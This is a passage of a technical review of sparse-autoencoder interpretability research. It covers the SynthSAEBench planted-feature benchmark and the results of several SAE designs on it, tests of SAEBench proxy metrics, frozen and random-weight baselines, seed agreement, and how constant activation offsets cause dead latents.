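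An ordinary feature is the special case of a region with only two archetypes, the origin and a point $a$. The region is then the line segment between them, which is a single direction with a limited magnitude. A circle doesn't fit as neatly, because the midpoint between two of its points lies inside the circle, not on it. The days of the week could still be the corners of a seven-sided region, with mixtures of days in between. But when Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts that were ambiguous between two days, the activations mostly moved inwards from one day or the other, not to a point between them.

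Planting such regions would require a score other than cosine similarity, which ignores length, because archetypes are points and their lengths matter. If two regions are always active together, adding a vector to every archetype of one and subtracting it from every archetype of the other leaves all the activations unchanged, so no method could recover the planted archetypes exactly.

### The case for keeping directions

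Engels and colleagues call their circles linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, so a sum of a few directions still describes every point. They don't regard the circles as a refutation of linear representation. Their results suggest that SAEs can find the right subspace. In Mistral 7B, changing the weekday in the plane found by an SAE worked nearly as well as changing it in a plane fitted to labelled prompts. The SAE's plane also worked two layers earlier, where the fitted plane had almost no effect.

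Directions may approximate curved features well enough for reconstruction, but they work less well for interpreting latents one at a time. Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B and found that, on average, the reconstruction of a manifold kept improving with more latents, well past the manifold's number of dimensions. On dates, some latents fired on years with the same last digit, and others carried information about the decade. Both kinds would be easy to label, but neither label would suggest that the model arranges the years along a single curve.

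## SynthSAEBench and its 16,384 planted features

Most planted-feature experiments isolate one complication, often with only a few features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso combined correlation, hierarchy, unequal frequencies and superposition in one dataset, SynthSAEBench-16k, with 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. Every feature is a single direction, so the dataset has no circles or other curved features. They published the generator with all its settings, which lets researchers compare SAE designs on the same data.

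### Generating a sample

A full table of correlations between 16,384 features would have 268 million entries, so the generator uses a shortcut. Each feature depends to some degree on 25 shared random factors, and otherwise on randomness of its own. The correlations are then

$$\Sigma = FF^{\mathsf T} + \text{diag}(\delta)$$

where $F$ has one row per feature and one column per factor. Its entries are normal draws with a standard deviation of 0.1, and $\delta$ brings each feature's variance up to 1. Each sample takes six steps:

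1. Draw a normal value $g_i$ for every feature, with correlations $\Sigma$.
2. Let feature $i$ fire if $g_i$ exceeds $\Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$, the level that a standard normal draw exceeds with probability $p_i$. The correlations therefore leave each feature's own firing rate unchanged.
3. Draw a magnitude for each feature that fires. The mean falls from 5.0 for the most common feature to 4.0 for the rarest. The standard deviation differs between features and is typically around 0.5.
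4. Working down from the top of each tree, silence every child whose parent is silent. If several children of one parent are left, keep one at random.
5. Multiply each child's magnitude by its parent's magnitude divided by the parent's mean, so that a strong "dog" comes with a strong "poodle".
6. Add up the planted directions, weighted by these magnitudes, and add a constant bias of length 10.

Two values $g_i$ and $g_j$ typically have a correlation of about $0.1^2 \times \sqrt{25} = 0.05$, positive or negative. Even this small correlation matters for rare features, because they fire only in the tail of the distribution. If two features each fire on 1% of samples, the correlation raises or lowers the chance that one fires when the other does by about a third. In Conjecture's toy data, the corresponding change was about 3%.

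The firing probabilities $p_i$ follow a Zipfian curve, falling as a power of rank from 0.4 to 0.0005. The hierarchy consists of 128 trees, each with three levels of four-way branching below the root. This gives 85 features per tree and 10,880 in total (the paper reports 10,884). The other features, about 5,500, have no parents or children.

Without a correction, step 4 would make the children too rare. Suppose a parent fires on 5% of samples and each of its four children should fire on 1%. Each child should then fire in 20% of the samples where the parent fires. The generator multiplies this 20% by 1.6 to allow for the three competing siblings, so it draws each child with probability 32%. When the parent fires, at least one child is drawn 79% of the time, and exactly one of those drawn is kept. Each child therefore fires in 19.7% of the parent's samples, close to the intended 20%. The correction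 ignores correlations between siblings, so the actual rates can differ from their targets.

### Which settings come from real models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the lengths of the activation vectors to those in Pythia-160m, a small open language model that also has 768 dimensions. In both, the lengths average about 28, with a standard deviation of about 5. The Zipfian curve is more loosely supported by the observation that concept frequencies in natural data follow power laws.

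Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the remaining settings, including the amount of hierarchy, are guesses. The L0 of 34 follows from the firing probabilities and the number of features, so they didn't choose it directly.

SynthSAEBench argues that 16,384 features can stand in for a much larger number, because going from 16,000 to a million hardly raises the cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour. This is reasonable for pairs of features, but interference on a sample also depends on how many features fire at once, and the real number could be well above 34.

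### Results for five designs

The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents and trains on 200 million samples, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end GPU. Over those samples, even the rarest feature fires about 100,000 times, so a shortage of data can't explain a poor score. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per setting. For the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, an automatic controller adjusted the penalty during training until the SAE reached its target L0.

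The benchmark's documentation, also by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, gives these averages:

| SAE | F1, L0 of 20 | F1, L0 of 25 | MCC, L0 of 20 | MCC, L0 of 25 | Explained variance, L0 of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.746 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
| BatchTopK | 0.818 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
| JumpReLU | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.675 | 0.693 | 0.835 |
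| L1 | 0.578 | 0.556 | 0.583 | 0.604 | 0.765 |

The Matryoshka SAE detects features best, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, and it also has the best MCC at an L0 of 25. Three of the other four designs reconstruct the data better. At an L0 of 20, the Matryoshka SAE falls just behind BatchTopK on MCC, apparently because some of its latents almost never fire at low L0.

F1 and MCC have standard deviations below 0.005 across seeds, but the seeds change only the training of the SAE. Every run uses the same draw of planted features, so these deviations don't measure how the ranking would change on another dataset generated with the same settings.

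The ranking also reflects some tuning. With its usual settings, the JumpReLU SAE had about 200 dead latents, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed its starting threshold and auxiliary loss. They also gave the Matryoshka SAE a new auxiliary loss that trains the inactive latents of each prefix on that prefix's own error. They kept these changes because results on the benchmark improved. The ranking doesn't include the TopK SAE, which recovered by far the most planted features when Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on their own synthetic data. The Matryoshka SAE missed more than 90% of the features in that test, so its lead on SynthSAEBench may not hold on other data.

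### Precision, recall and the choice of L0

Raising the L0 increased recall and lowered precision for these SAEs. Part of this is arithmetic. If the latents stand for the 4,096 most common features, about 25 of them should fire on an average sample. An SAE with an L0 of 45 must then be wrong on at least 20 of its 45 firings, and one with an L0 of 15 must miss at least 10 of the 25. (The published precision and recall are averages over latents, so these limits apply to them only loosely.)

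BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs detect features much better at an L0 of 20 than at 25, even though 25 should suit every design. The documentation attributes this to absorption, in which a child's latent also supplies its parent's direction. The SAE then needs fewer latents to rebuild the sample. If it must still use 25, the extra latents fire when their features are absent, which lowers precision. Consistent with this explanation, the Matryoshka SAE, whose loss discourages absorption, does best at 25.

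To find out how well any linear readout could do, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic-regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common features. Unlike an SAE, a probe learns from labels that mark when its feature fires. On average, the probes had a precision of 0.980, a recall of 0.968 and an F1 of 0.974. One weighted sum of the activations per feature can therefore detect these features almost perfectly, so the SAEs' lower scores come from how they learn or from the limits placed on them.

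### Better reconstruction from more crowded data

The matching-pursuit SAE has the highest explained variance in the table, 0.835, and the lowest F1. The 4,096 most common features account for about 25 of the 34 firings on an average sample, so by a rough calculation, a dictionary containing exactly those features would explain about three quarters of the variance. The matching-pursuit SAE explains more than that, so it must be getting some of its accuracy by combining latents for some features to reconstruct others that have no latent.

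To test this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the 16,384 features but varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, with fewer dimensions producing more overlap. They held the L0 at 25 and scaled the number of training samples with the size of the SAE. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for every design except matching pursuit, where it rose even though MCC and F1 fell.

This happens because a greedy search can exploit accidental overlaps. At each step it picks the latent closest to what remains unexplained, whether or not the corresponding feature is present. In a space with few dimensions, some latent is always fairly close. With 4,096 random directions and 25 greedy steps, an untrained dictionary could explain roughly two thirds of a random vector in 256 dimensions, about a quarter in 768 and about an eighth in 1,536. An ordinary SAE encoder doesn't search, so it has much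 less opportunity to exploit such overlaps.

The SAEs account for only part of the low recovery in 256 dimensions. The compressed-sensing rule of thumb used earlier gives 420 as the number of dimensions needed to identify 34 active features out of 16,384, so a sample in 256 dimensions may not determine which features fired. The crossing of the two trends is still clear evidence against choosing a design by its reconstruction error.

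Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more expressive encoders overfit in general, and that this may be why simple SAE encoders are hard to beat despite their proven amortisation gap. Later work on the same benchmark supports a milder version of this claim. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin had Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly propose and test changes to the Matryoshka SAE. The resulting SAE reached an F1 of 0.97, the same as the probes, and an MCC of 0.84.

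One of the changes replaced the encoder with a version of LISTA, a dictionary-learning algorithm from 2010. It encodes the activation, then uses the reconstruction error to correct the latent values over a few rounds. With more than three rounds, explained variance rose but the latents tracked the planted features less well. Some extra computation in the encoder therefore seems to help, but too much leads to overfitting.

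A commenter on that post reported an F1 of 0.989 from a correction applied only after training. For each latent that fires, the correction subtracts the contributions of all the other latents from the activation, then sets the latent to zero if the remainder's projection onto the latent's direction is too small. This directly removes firings caused by interference, which a linear probe can't do, and may explain why the score was higher than the probes'.

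These gains may be partly specific to this dataset. Chanin suspects that Claude over-optimised for this one synthetic model and plans a set of models with different properties. Another commenter pointed out that an automated search can try so many ideas that some will raise the score by luck.

### Changing the other settings

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the correlations, the magnitudes and the hierarchy. Stronger correlations had a smaller effect than more overlap and no consistent effect on MCC, possibly because hierarchy, an extreme form of correlation, had already caused most of the damage.

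When a feature's magnitude varied more between firings, MCC rose for every design and F1 fell. Greater variation makes the strongest firings stand out from the interference, so the feature's direction is easier to learn, but it also makes the weakest firings harder to distinguish from the interference. The comparison between designs stayed broadly the same, with the Matryoshka SAE best at recovery and the matching-pursuit SAE best at reconstruction.

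The same general pattern held when the data had a deeper hierarchy. This version had 128 trees, with two children per parent and six levels below the root, so 16,256 of the 16,384 features belonged to a tree.

### The lower-bound claim

In their ICML 2026 abstract, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a "controlled lower-bound test", reasoning that a design that fails on linear features is unlikely to work on a language model. This argument holds only if the synthetic task is no harder than the real one in other respects.

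SynthSAEBench is probably easier than a real language model in several ways. Its data has no background noise, the experimenter can generate as many samples as needed, and no feature was designed to fire less than once in 2,000 samples. The true L0 is known, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess a target. Interference may also be much worse in a language model if several hundred features fire at once.

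The hierarchy in SynthSAEBench may be stricter than in a real network. Earlier toy experiments found weaker absorption when a child feature sometimes fired without its parent or when the parent's magnitude varied. In SynthSAEBench, a child never fires without its parent, and varying the parent's magnitude reduces absorption less because the child's magnitude scales with it. The two directions therefore appear together in a nearly fixed ratio, and a single latent can represent the pair accurately. If real hierarchies are looser, a design that avoids absorption will gain more on this benchmark than on a real network.

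The placement of features could also make the task harder. A trained network might give less overlap to features that often fire together, which would reduce interference where it does the most harm. The generator instead places features at random and then pushes them slightly apart, regardless of which ones fire together, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well an SAE would perform with a more helpful arrangement.

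The probes show that the data isn't too hard for every method, and the later SAEs show that a method can reach a high F1 without labels. Neither result shows that the difficulties occur in realistic proportions. A complete failure on this data is therefore a strong warning about a design, but a gap of a few hundredths between two designs is weak evidence about which would do better on a language model.

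### A dictionary that is too small on purpose

The benchmark has four times as many planted features as the recommended SAE has latents, which makes it a harder test than most earlier ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that researchers face the same mismatch on language models, so recovering features despite it is the problem to solve. This is their reply to the objection a critic could raise, that the test is unfair to SAEs.

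That is a good reason to test narrow SAEs, but it changes what a low MCC means. Chanin later trained a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true feature values, in effect a perfect encoder, and reported an MCC of only about 0.87. The decoder lowers its reconstruction error by mixing features that have no latent into the directions of correlated features that do, which is called hedging. Suppose a parent has a latent but its four children don't, and each child accompanies it a fifth of the time. The best decoder direction for the parent then contains 0.2 of each child, so its cosine with the planted direction falls to 0.93. Grandchildren and other correlated features without latents lower it further.

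*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* shows that an MCC of 1 is possible at this width by building a dictionary by hand from the first 4,096 planted directions. But training for reconstruction moves an SAE away from this dictionary, so the Matryoshka SAE's 0.79 is better compared with 0.87 than with 1. Chanin was surprised that narrowness didn't limit F1 as well. A latent can fire at the right times even when its decoder direction contains parts of other features.

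This weakens one of the paper's broader conclusions. When SAEs do poorly on language models, people often suggest that the models' features aren't linear. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude from their results that the bottleneck is SAE design and training, not the linear hypothesis. Their experiments do show that SAEs can fail when every feature is linear. But some of the missing MCC comes from the width they chose, and an SAE on a language model could suffer from both poor training and nonlinear features. An SAE with 16,384 latents, one per planted feature, would help separate the effects of width and design. Work by Korznikov and colleagues and work on natural gradient flow suggests that width isn't the only problem, since SAEs with as many latents as planted features also missed many of them.

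## Whether results on planted data carry over to language models

Researchers can rank SAE designs on SynthSAEBench because they know which features it contains. On a language model, they have to use proxy metrics, which test whether latents are useful for tasks such as classifying texts or editing the model's output. SAEBench is the standard collection of these metrics. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin used planted data to test the proxies. If a proxy works, SAEs that recover the planted features better should score higher on it.

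### Testing the proxies on planted features

Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents on the SynthSAEBench data, covering five designs at seven values of L0. Three SAEBench metrics need only activations and labels, so they have planted versions:

- Sparse probing picks the k latents that best separate samples with a property from samples without it, trains a classifier on those latents, and reports its accuracy.
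- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the N latents that matter most to a classifier for one class, and measures how much more this harms that classifier than the classifiers for related classes.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on samples where a target property and an unwanted one always occur together. It then switches off the N latents most associated with the unwanted property and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears.

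In the planted versions, a property is whether one feature fires or a logical combination of several features, since a human concept may not correspond to a single feature. Some tasks use features outside the 4,096 most common ones. The SAEs shouldn't have latents for these features, so a metric that generally tracks SAE quality should show little relation to it on these tasks.

The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and MCC. A value of 1 means both rank the SAEs in the same order, and −1 means the orders are reversed.

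| Metric | k = 1 or N = 10 | k = 4 or N = 100 | k = 16 or N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features outside the top 4,096 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Two unrelated rankings of 35 items would have a correlation between about −0.33 and 0.33 in 95% of cases, so most of these values are too large to be chance.

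Sparse probing does best, but it saturates. With 16 latents, its accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A classifier with 16 latents can probably recover a feature that the SAE has spread over several of them, so a near-perfect probing score is weak evidence that the SAE separated the features well.

At its standard setting of N = 10, TPP is uncorrelated with MCC and has a correlation of −0.69 with F1. It also tracks MCC better on features the SAEs lack the capacity to represent than on those they should have learned. SCR looks acceptable at N = 10, but at N = 500, where it switches off about an eighth of the dictionary, it gives higher scores to worse SAEs.

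These verdicts depend partly on whether a metric is compared with MCC or F1. Chanin counts a metric as valid if it tracks either one, because the two give different best values of L0. For four of the five designs, F1 falls as L0 rises, while MCC holds steady or rises slightly. Sparse probing on single features with 16 latents has a correlation of 0.49 with MCC but −0.22 with F1.

### A perfect dictionary and some broken ones

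Chanin also tested an oracle dictionary built by hand from the first 4,096 planted directions. Its MCC is 1, and its F1 is also 1 because its encoder returns the features' true magnitudes. At N = 10, the oracle scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

The fixed value of N may be responsible. If the unwanted property is a single feature, the oracle represents it with one latent, so the other nine latents that SCR switches off belong to other features. Switching those off is more likely to hurt than help. An SAE that spreads the unwanted feature over ten latents would benefit from losing all ten. This would also explain why a larger N favours worse SAEs.

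The opposite check uses SAEs that should fail. Chanin gave some SAEs random weights and shuffled the decoder directions of another, so each latent added a different latent's direction. Shuffling ruins the reconstruction. Sparse probing can't detect the shuffling because it uses only the encoder, and MCC can't because the set of directions is unchanged.

Chanin repeated two of these checks on a public 16,384-latent SAE for Gemma-2-2B and added two metrics that require a real language model. In autointerp, one language model describes what a latent fires on, and another uses the description to predict where the latent fires in new text. RAVEL uses latents to edit one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, and checks whether other attributes stay the same.

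| SAE | Sparse probing | Autointerp | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

Every metric gave the random SAE a lower score than the trained one. But the random SAE still scored 0.744 on sparse probing, and someone who didn't know that baseline could mistake it for a mediocre trained SAE. SCR, which did badly on planted data, easily detected the shuffled decoder, while sparse probing did not detect it at all. The TPP score also fell, but it was very noisy for the trained SAE, with a standard deviation of 0.029.

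### Changing the planted data

To check whether the conclusions were specific to one dataset, Chanin trained five new SAEs on each of three variants. SCR's correlation with MCC at N = 10 was 0.90 when feature magnitudes varied more, 0.30 when features fired half as often, and −0.10 when they fired 1.5 times as often, so someone who tested only the first variant would have recommended SCR.

Chanin considers this swing too large to be noise from the choice of tasks. But each correlation is also very imprecise because it covers only five SAEs, too few to represent the range of possible ones. By a standard approximation, 0.90 and −0.10 are only about 1.5 standard errors apart. The swing is a good reason not to rely on a single planted dataset, but it doesn't show that firing rates or magnitudes caused the difference.

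TPP's failure may also be specific to the standard data. When Chanin included the oracle and the broken SAEs, TPP's correlation with MCC at N = 10 was 0.18 on the standard data and between 0.65 and 0.77 on the three variants.

Chanin's experiments on Gemma-2-2B are a separate check. He trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them repeatedly during training, on the assumption that a good metric should rise as an SAE trains. With N at 50 or more, SCR fell during training for all four SAEs, which agrees with its poor record on planted data at large N. By contrast, TPP tracked MCC better on planted data as N grew, but on Gemma it rose during training at N = 10 and fell at N = 500, again for all four SAEs. Someone who chose N from the planted data would therefore have picked a large value, at which TPP falls as an SAE trains on Gemma.

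Proxy metrics for language models are noisy, which makes small differences hard to check. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma that differed in one setting, with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the four, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. If one design leads another by a few hundredths on planted data, researchers will often be unable to confirm or refute that lead on a language model with current metrics.

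### Five shared patterns

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that performance on SynthSAEBench does transfer, because five patterns appear both there and in SAEs trained on language models:

1. Matryoshka SAEs have the best latents despite poor reconstruction.
2. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but have poor latents.
3. SAE latents detect features less accurately than classifiers trained with labels.
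4. A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision.
5. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform almost equally.

Researchers had observed all five patterns in language models before the benchmark existed. Reproducing a known result is weaker evidence than predicting an unknown one, because people who know the result may choose data that produces it, even unintentionally. This is less of a concern for the first two patterns, which persisted across variations in the data and so don't depend on one careful choice of settings.

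Some of the patterns, such as the advantage of classifiers trained with labels and the tradeoff between precision and recall, would probably appear on almost any data. The first two patterns are more informative because they concern how particular designs rank. However, the evidence for the first pattern in language models comes partly from SAEBench, which includes SCR and TPP.

One result may not carry over. TopK did far better than the other designs on the planted data of Korznikov and colleagues, but they found no sign of this advantage on Gemma. However, their Gemma metrics may be unable to detect it.

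Researchers could test more convincingly whether results carry over by ranking several new designs on planted data and publishing the ranking before training those designs on a language model. The SAE that Claude optimised for SynthSAEBench would be an obvious design to include. Even if the ranking held, the test would cover only the phenomena that someone had thought to plant, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns".

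### SAEs with frozen weights

Korznikov and colleagues approached the problem from the other side. If the usual metrics reward true features, an SAE that can't learn its directions should score much worse than one that can. They trained three such baselines on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
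- The soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They report that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing with RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72), and come close on explained variance (0.79 against 0.85). Each pair uses whichever baseline did best on that metric. The results for a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 160 show that no single baseline did well on everything:

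| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder's reconstruction is less surprising than it looks. By the same arithmetic as for the crowded synthetic data, a greedy search that picks 160 of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions could explain roughly 70% of a random vector. Korznikov and colleagues also improved this baseline by drawing its directions to match the covariance of real activations. With uniformly random directions, explained variance fell to 0.43.

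The soft-frozen decoder did best overall, but it is also the least random. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to give it a cosine of

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

with any feature at right angles to its starting point. The best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with that feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any latent, and conclude that the baseline must work through "vanishingly small adjustments". Their calculation does rule out a close match. It doesn't rule out latents that each contain a large component of a true feature.

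They also tried stricter limits. With a limit of 0.95, a latent can reach a cosine of only about 0.31 with a perpendicular feature. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but sparse probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. This supports their main point better than the headline comparison does, because the metrics meant to measure latent quality barely changed when the latents lost much of their freedom.

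In significance tests on probing and editing, trained SAEs were significantly better than the fully frozen versions in 39 of 48 comparisons across two designs and three layers in the two models, but significantly better than the soft-frozen decoder in only 2 of 12. With three seeds per SAE, the lack of a significant difference could also be due to too little data.

Another problem with causal editing is its high floor. The score averages whether the target attribute changed and whether the other attributes stayed the same. An edit that does nothing fails the first test and passes the second, so it scores about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE collapsed and explained none of the variance, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Nearly equal scores on that model are therefore weak evidence of what either SAE learned.

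Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs as such, and the evidence supports little more than that. Because baselines can also score well on these metrics, a good score doesn't show that an SAE recovered the underlying features, though trained SAEs may still have recovered some of them.

### SAEs on untrained transformers

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared SAEs trained on the fully trained models with SAEs trained on the same models before training and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's usual vector.

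The interpretability score measured how well a language model could judge, from a latent's description, whether the latent fired on highlighted words in a text. At the largest model size, scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. At the smallest sizes, randomised networks scored lower than trained ones.

It would be wrong to conclude that the SAEs had invented these features. A random network still receives real text, and the same word always enters it as the same vector. If the input is a sparse sum of planted directions, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives another sparse sum with the same coefficients:

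$$W x = \sum_i c_i\, (W d_i)$$

A random linear layer therefore moves the features to new directions without destroying them. An experimenter who knows $W$ could score an SAE's recovery against the directions $W d_i$.

Real layers aren't linear, so Heap and colleagues passed the 2022 toy data through a random two-layer network. They could no longer compute MMCS on the outputs, because the nonlinear network left no known feature directions to compare with the learned ones. Instead, they measured how sparse the SAEs' codes could be at a given explained variance. The codes were slightly sparser when the network's input was the toy data than when it was Gaussian noise. The random network also seemed to make its inputs look sparser, even when they contained no planted features. An SAE's success at finding a sparse code may therefore partly reflect the network's architecture.

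The same measure suggests that planted data is unusually clean. Heap and colleagues applied it to GloVe, a set of vectors that represent English words, and found a smaller gap between the real vectors and matching Gaussian noise than for the toy data. This is a direct but rough reason to expect recovery to be harder on language.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised transformers when they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different words or word fragments. In the randomised networks, latents tended to fire on only one or a few. In the trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract properties. The interpretability scores did not reflect this difference because a latent that fires on a single word is very easy to describe.

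### Agreement between training runs

Seed agreement could substitute for ground truth, because measuring it requires only two SAEs trained from different random starts. Song and colleagues proposed computing MCC between the two learned dictionaries and validated the idea on planted data, where they could also compute the true MCC. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports that Paulo and Belrose found only about 30% of features were shared between runs.

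The relation between agreement and recovery is simple when errors are random. Suppose each latent has a cosine of $r$ with its true feature, and the errors in the two runs are independent. In a space with many dimensions, the errors are then nearly perpendicular, and two latents for the same feature have a cosine of about

$$r \times r = r^2$$

A recovery of 0.97 gives an agreement of about 0.94, and a recovery of 0.7 gives about 0.49. Agreement therefore underestimates recovery in this case.

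Hedging and absorption break this relation, because the training loss pushes every run towards the same error. The single latent for two strongly correlated features, described earlier, had a cosine of only 0.78 with the feature it should have represented, yet two runs that reached that solution would agree perfectly. The validation by Song and colleagues is unlikely to have exposed this problem, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list it among toy experiments with independent features. It also used only eight dimensions, and even random dictionaries match fairly well in so few dimensions.

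Low agreement is also ambiguous, because a narrow SAE has to leave out most features, and two SAEs could each learn correct directions for different ones. If two SAEs with 4,096 latents each perfectly learned a random quarter of SynthSAEBench's 16,384 features, they would share only about 25% of their learned features. In practice, both SAEs should favour the most common features, so an overlap that low would suggest some errors.

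### Constant offsets in real activations

Most planted datasets omit the large constant offsets found in some real activations. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* links these offsets to dead latents.

An offset can kill latents because it adds the same amount to a latent's input on every sample. Write the activation as $s + \mu$, where $s$ varies between samples and $\mu$ is the offset. A latent with encoder direction $w$ then receives

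$$w \cdot s + w \cdot \mu$$

Suppose the activation has 768 dimensions, $s$ has a length of about 28, and the offset is ten times as long. If a latent's encoder direction $w$ is a random unit vector, its dot product with $s$ varies by about 1 from sample to sample. Its dot product with the offset is constant across samples but differs between latents, with a typical size of about 10. In a ReLU SAE without an encoder bias, about 38% of the latents would start with a constant input below −3 and would almost never fire. A ReLU latent that doesn't fire gets no training signal from the reconstruction error, so it tends to stay dead. In a TopK SAE, the latents with the largest constant inputs would be selected on nearly every sample, whatever features were present.

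Subtracting the offset before encoding removes the problem. The SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained subtract the decoder bias from each activation, which works once that bias matches the offset. But a bias that starts at zero may not reach the offset before training ends. Adam, the usual optimiser, changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step. At a typical rate of 0.0003, a bias would need more than 900,000 steps to reach an offset of 280 in one coordinate, whereas Chanin's longest training runs on Gemma took about 366,000. Starting the bias at the average activation avoids this delay.

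Offsets also weaken the 2022 argument that dead latents indicate an oversized dictionary, because in a real network the offset can cause latents to die even when the dictionary is far too small.
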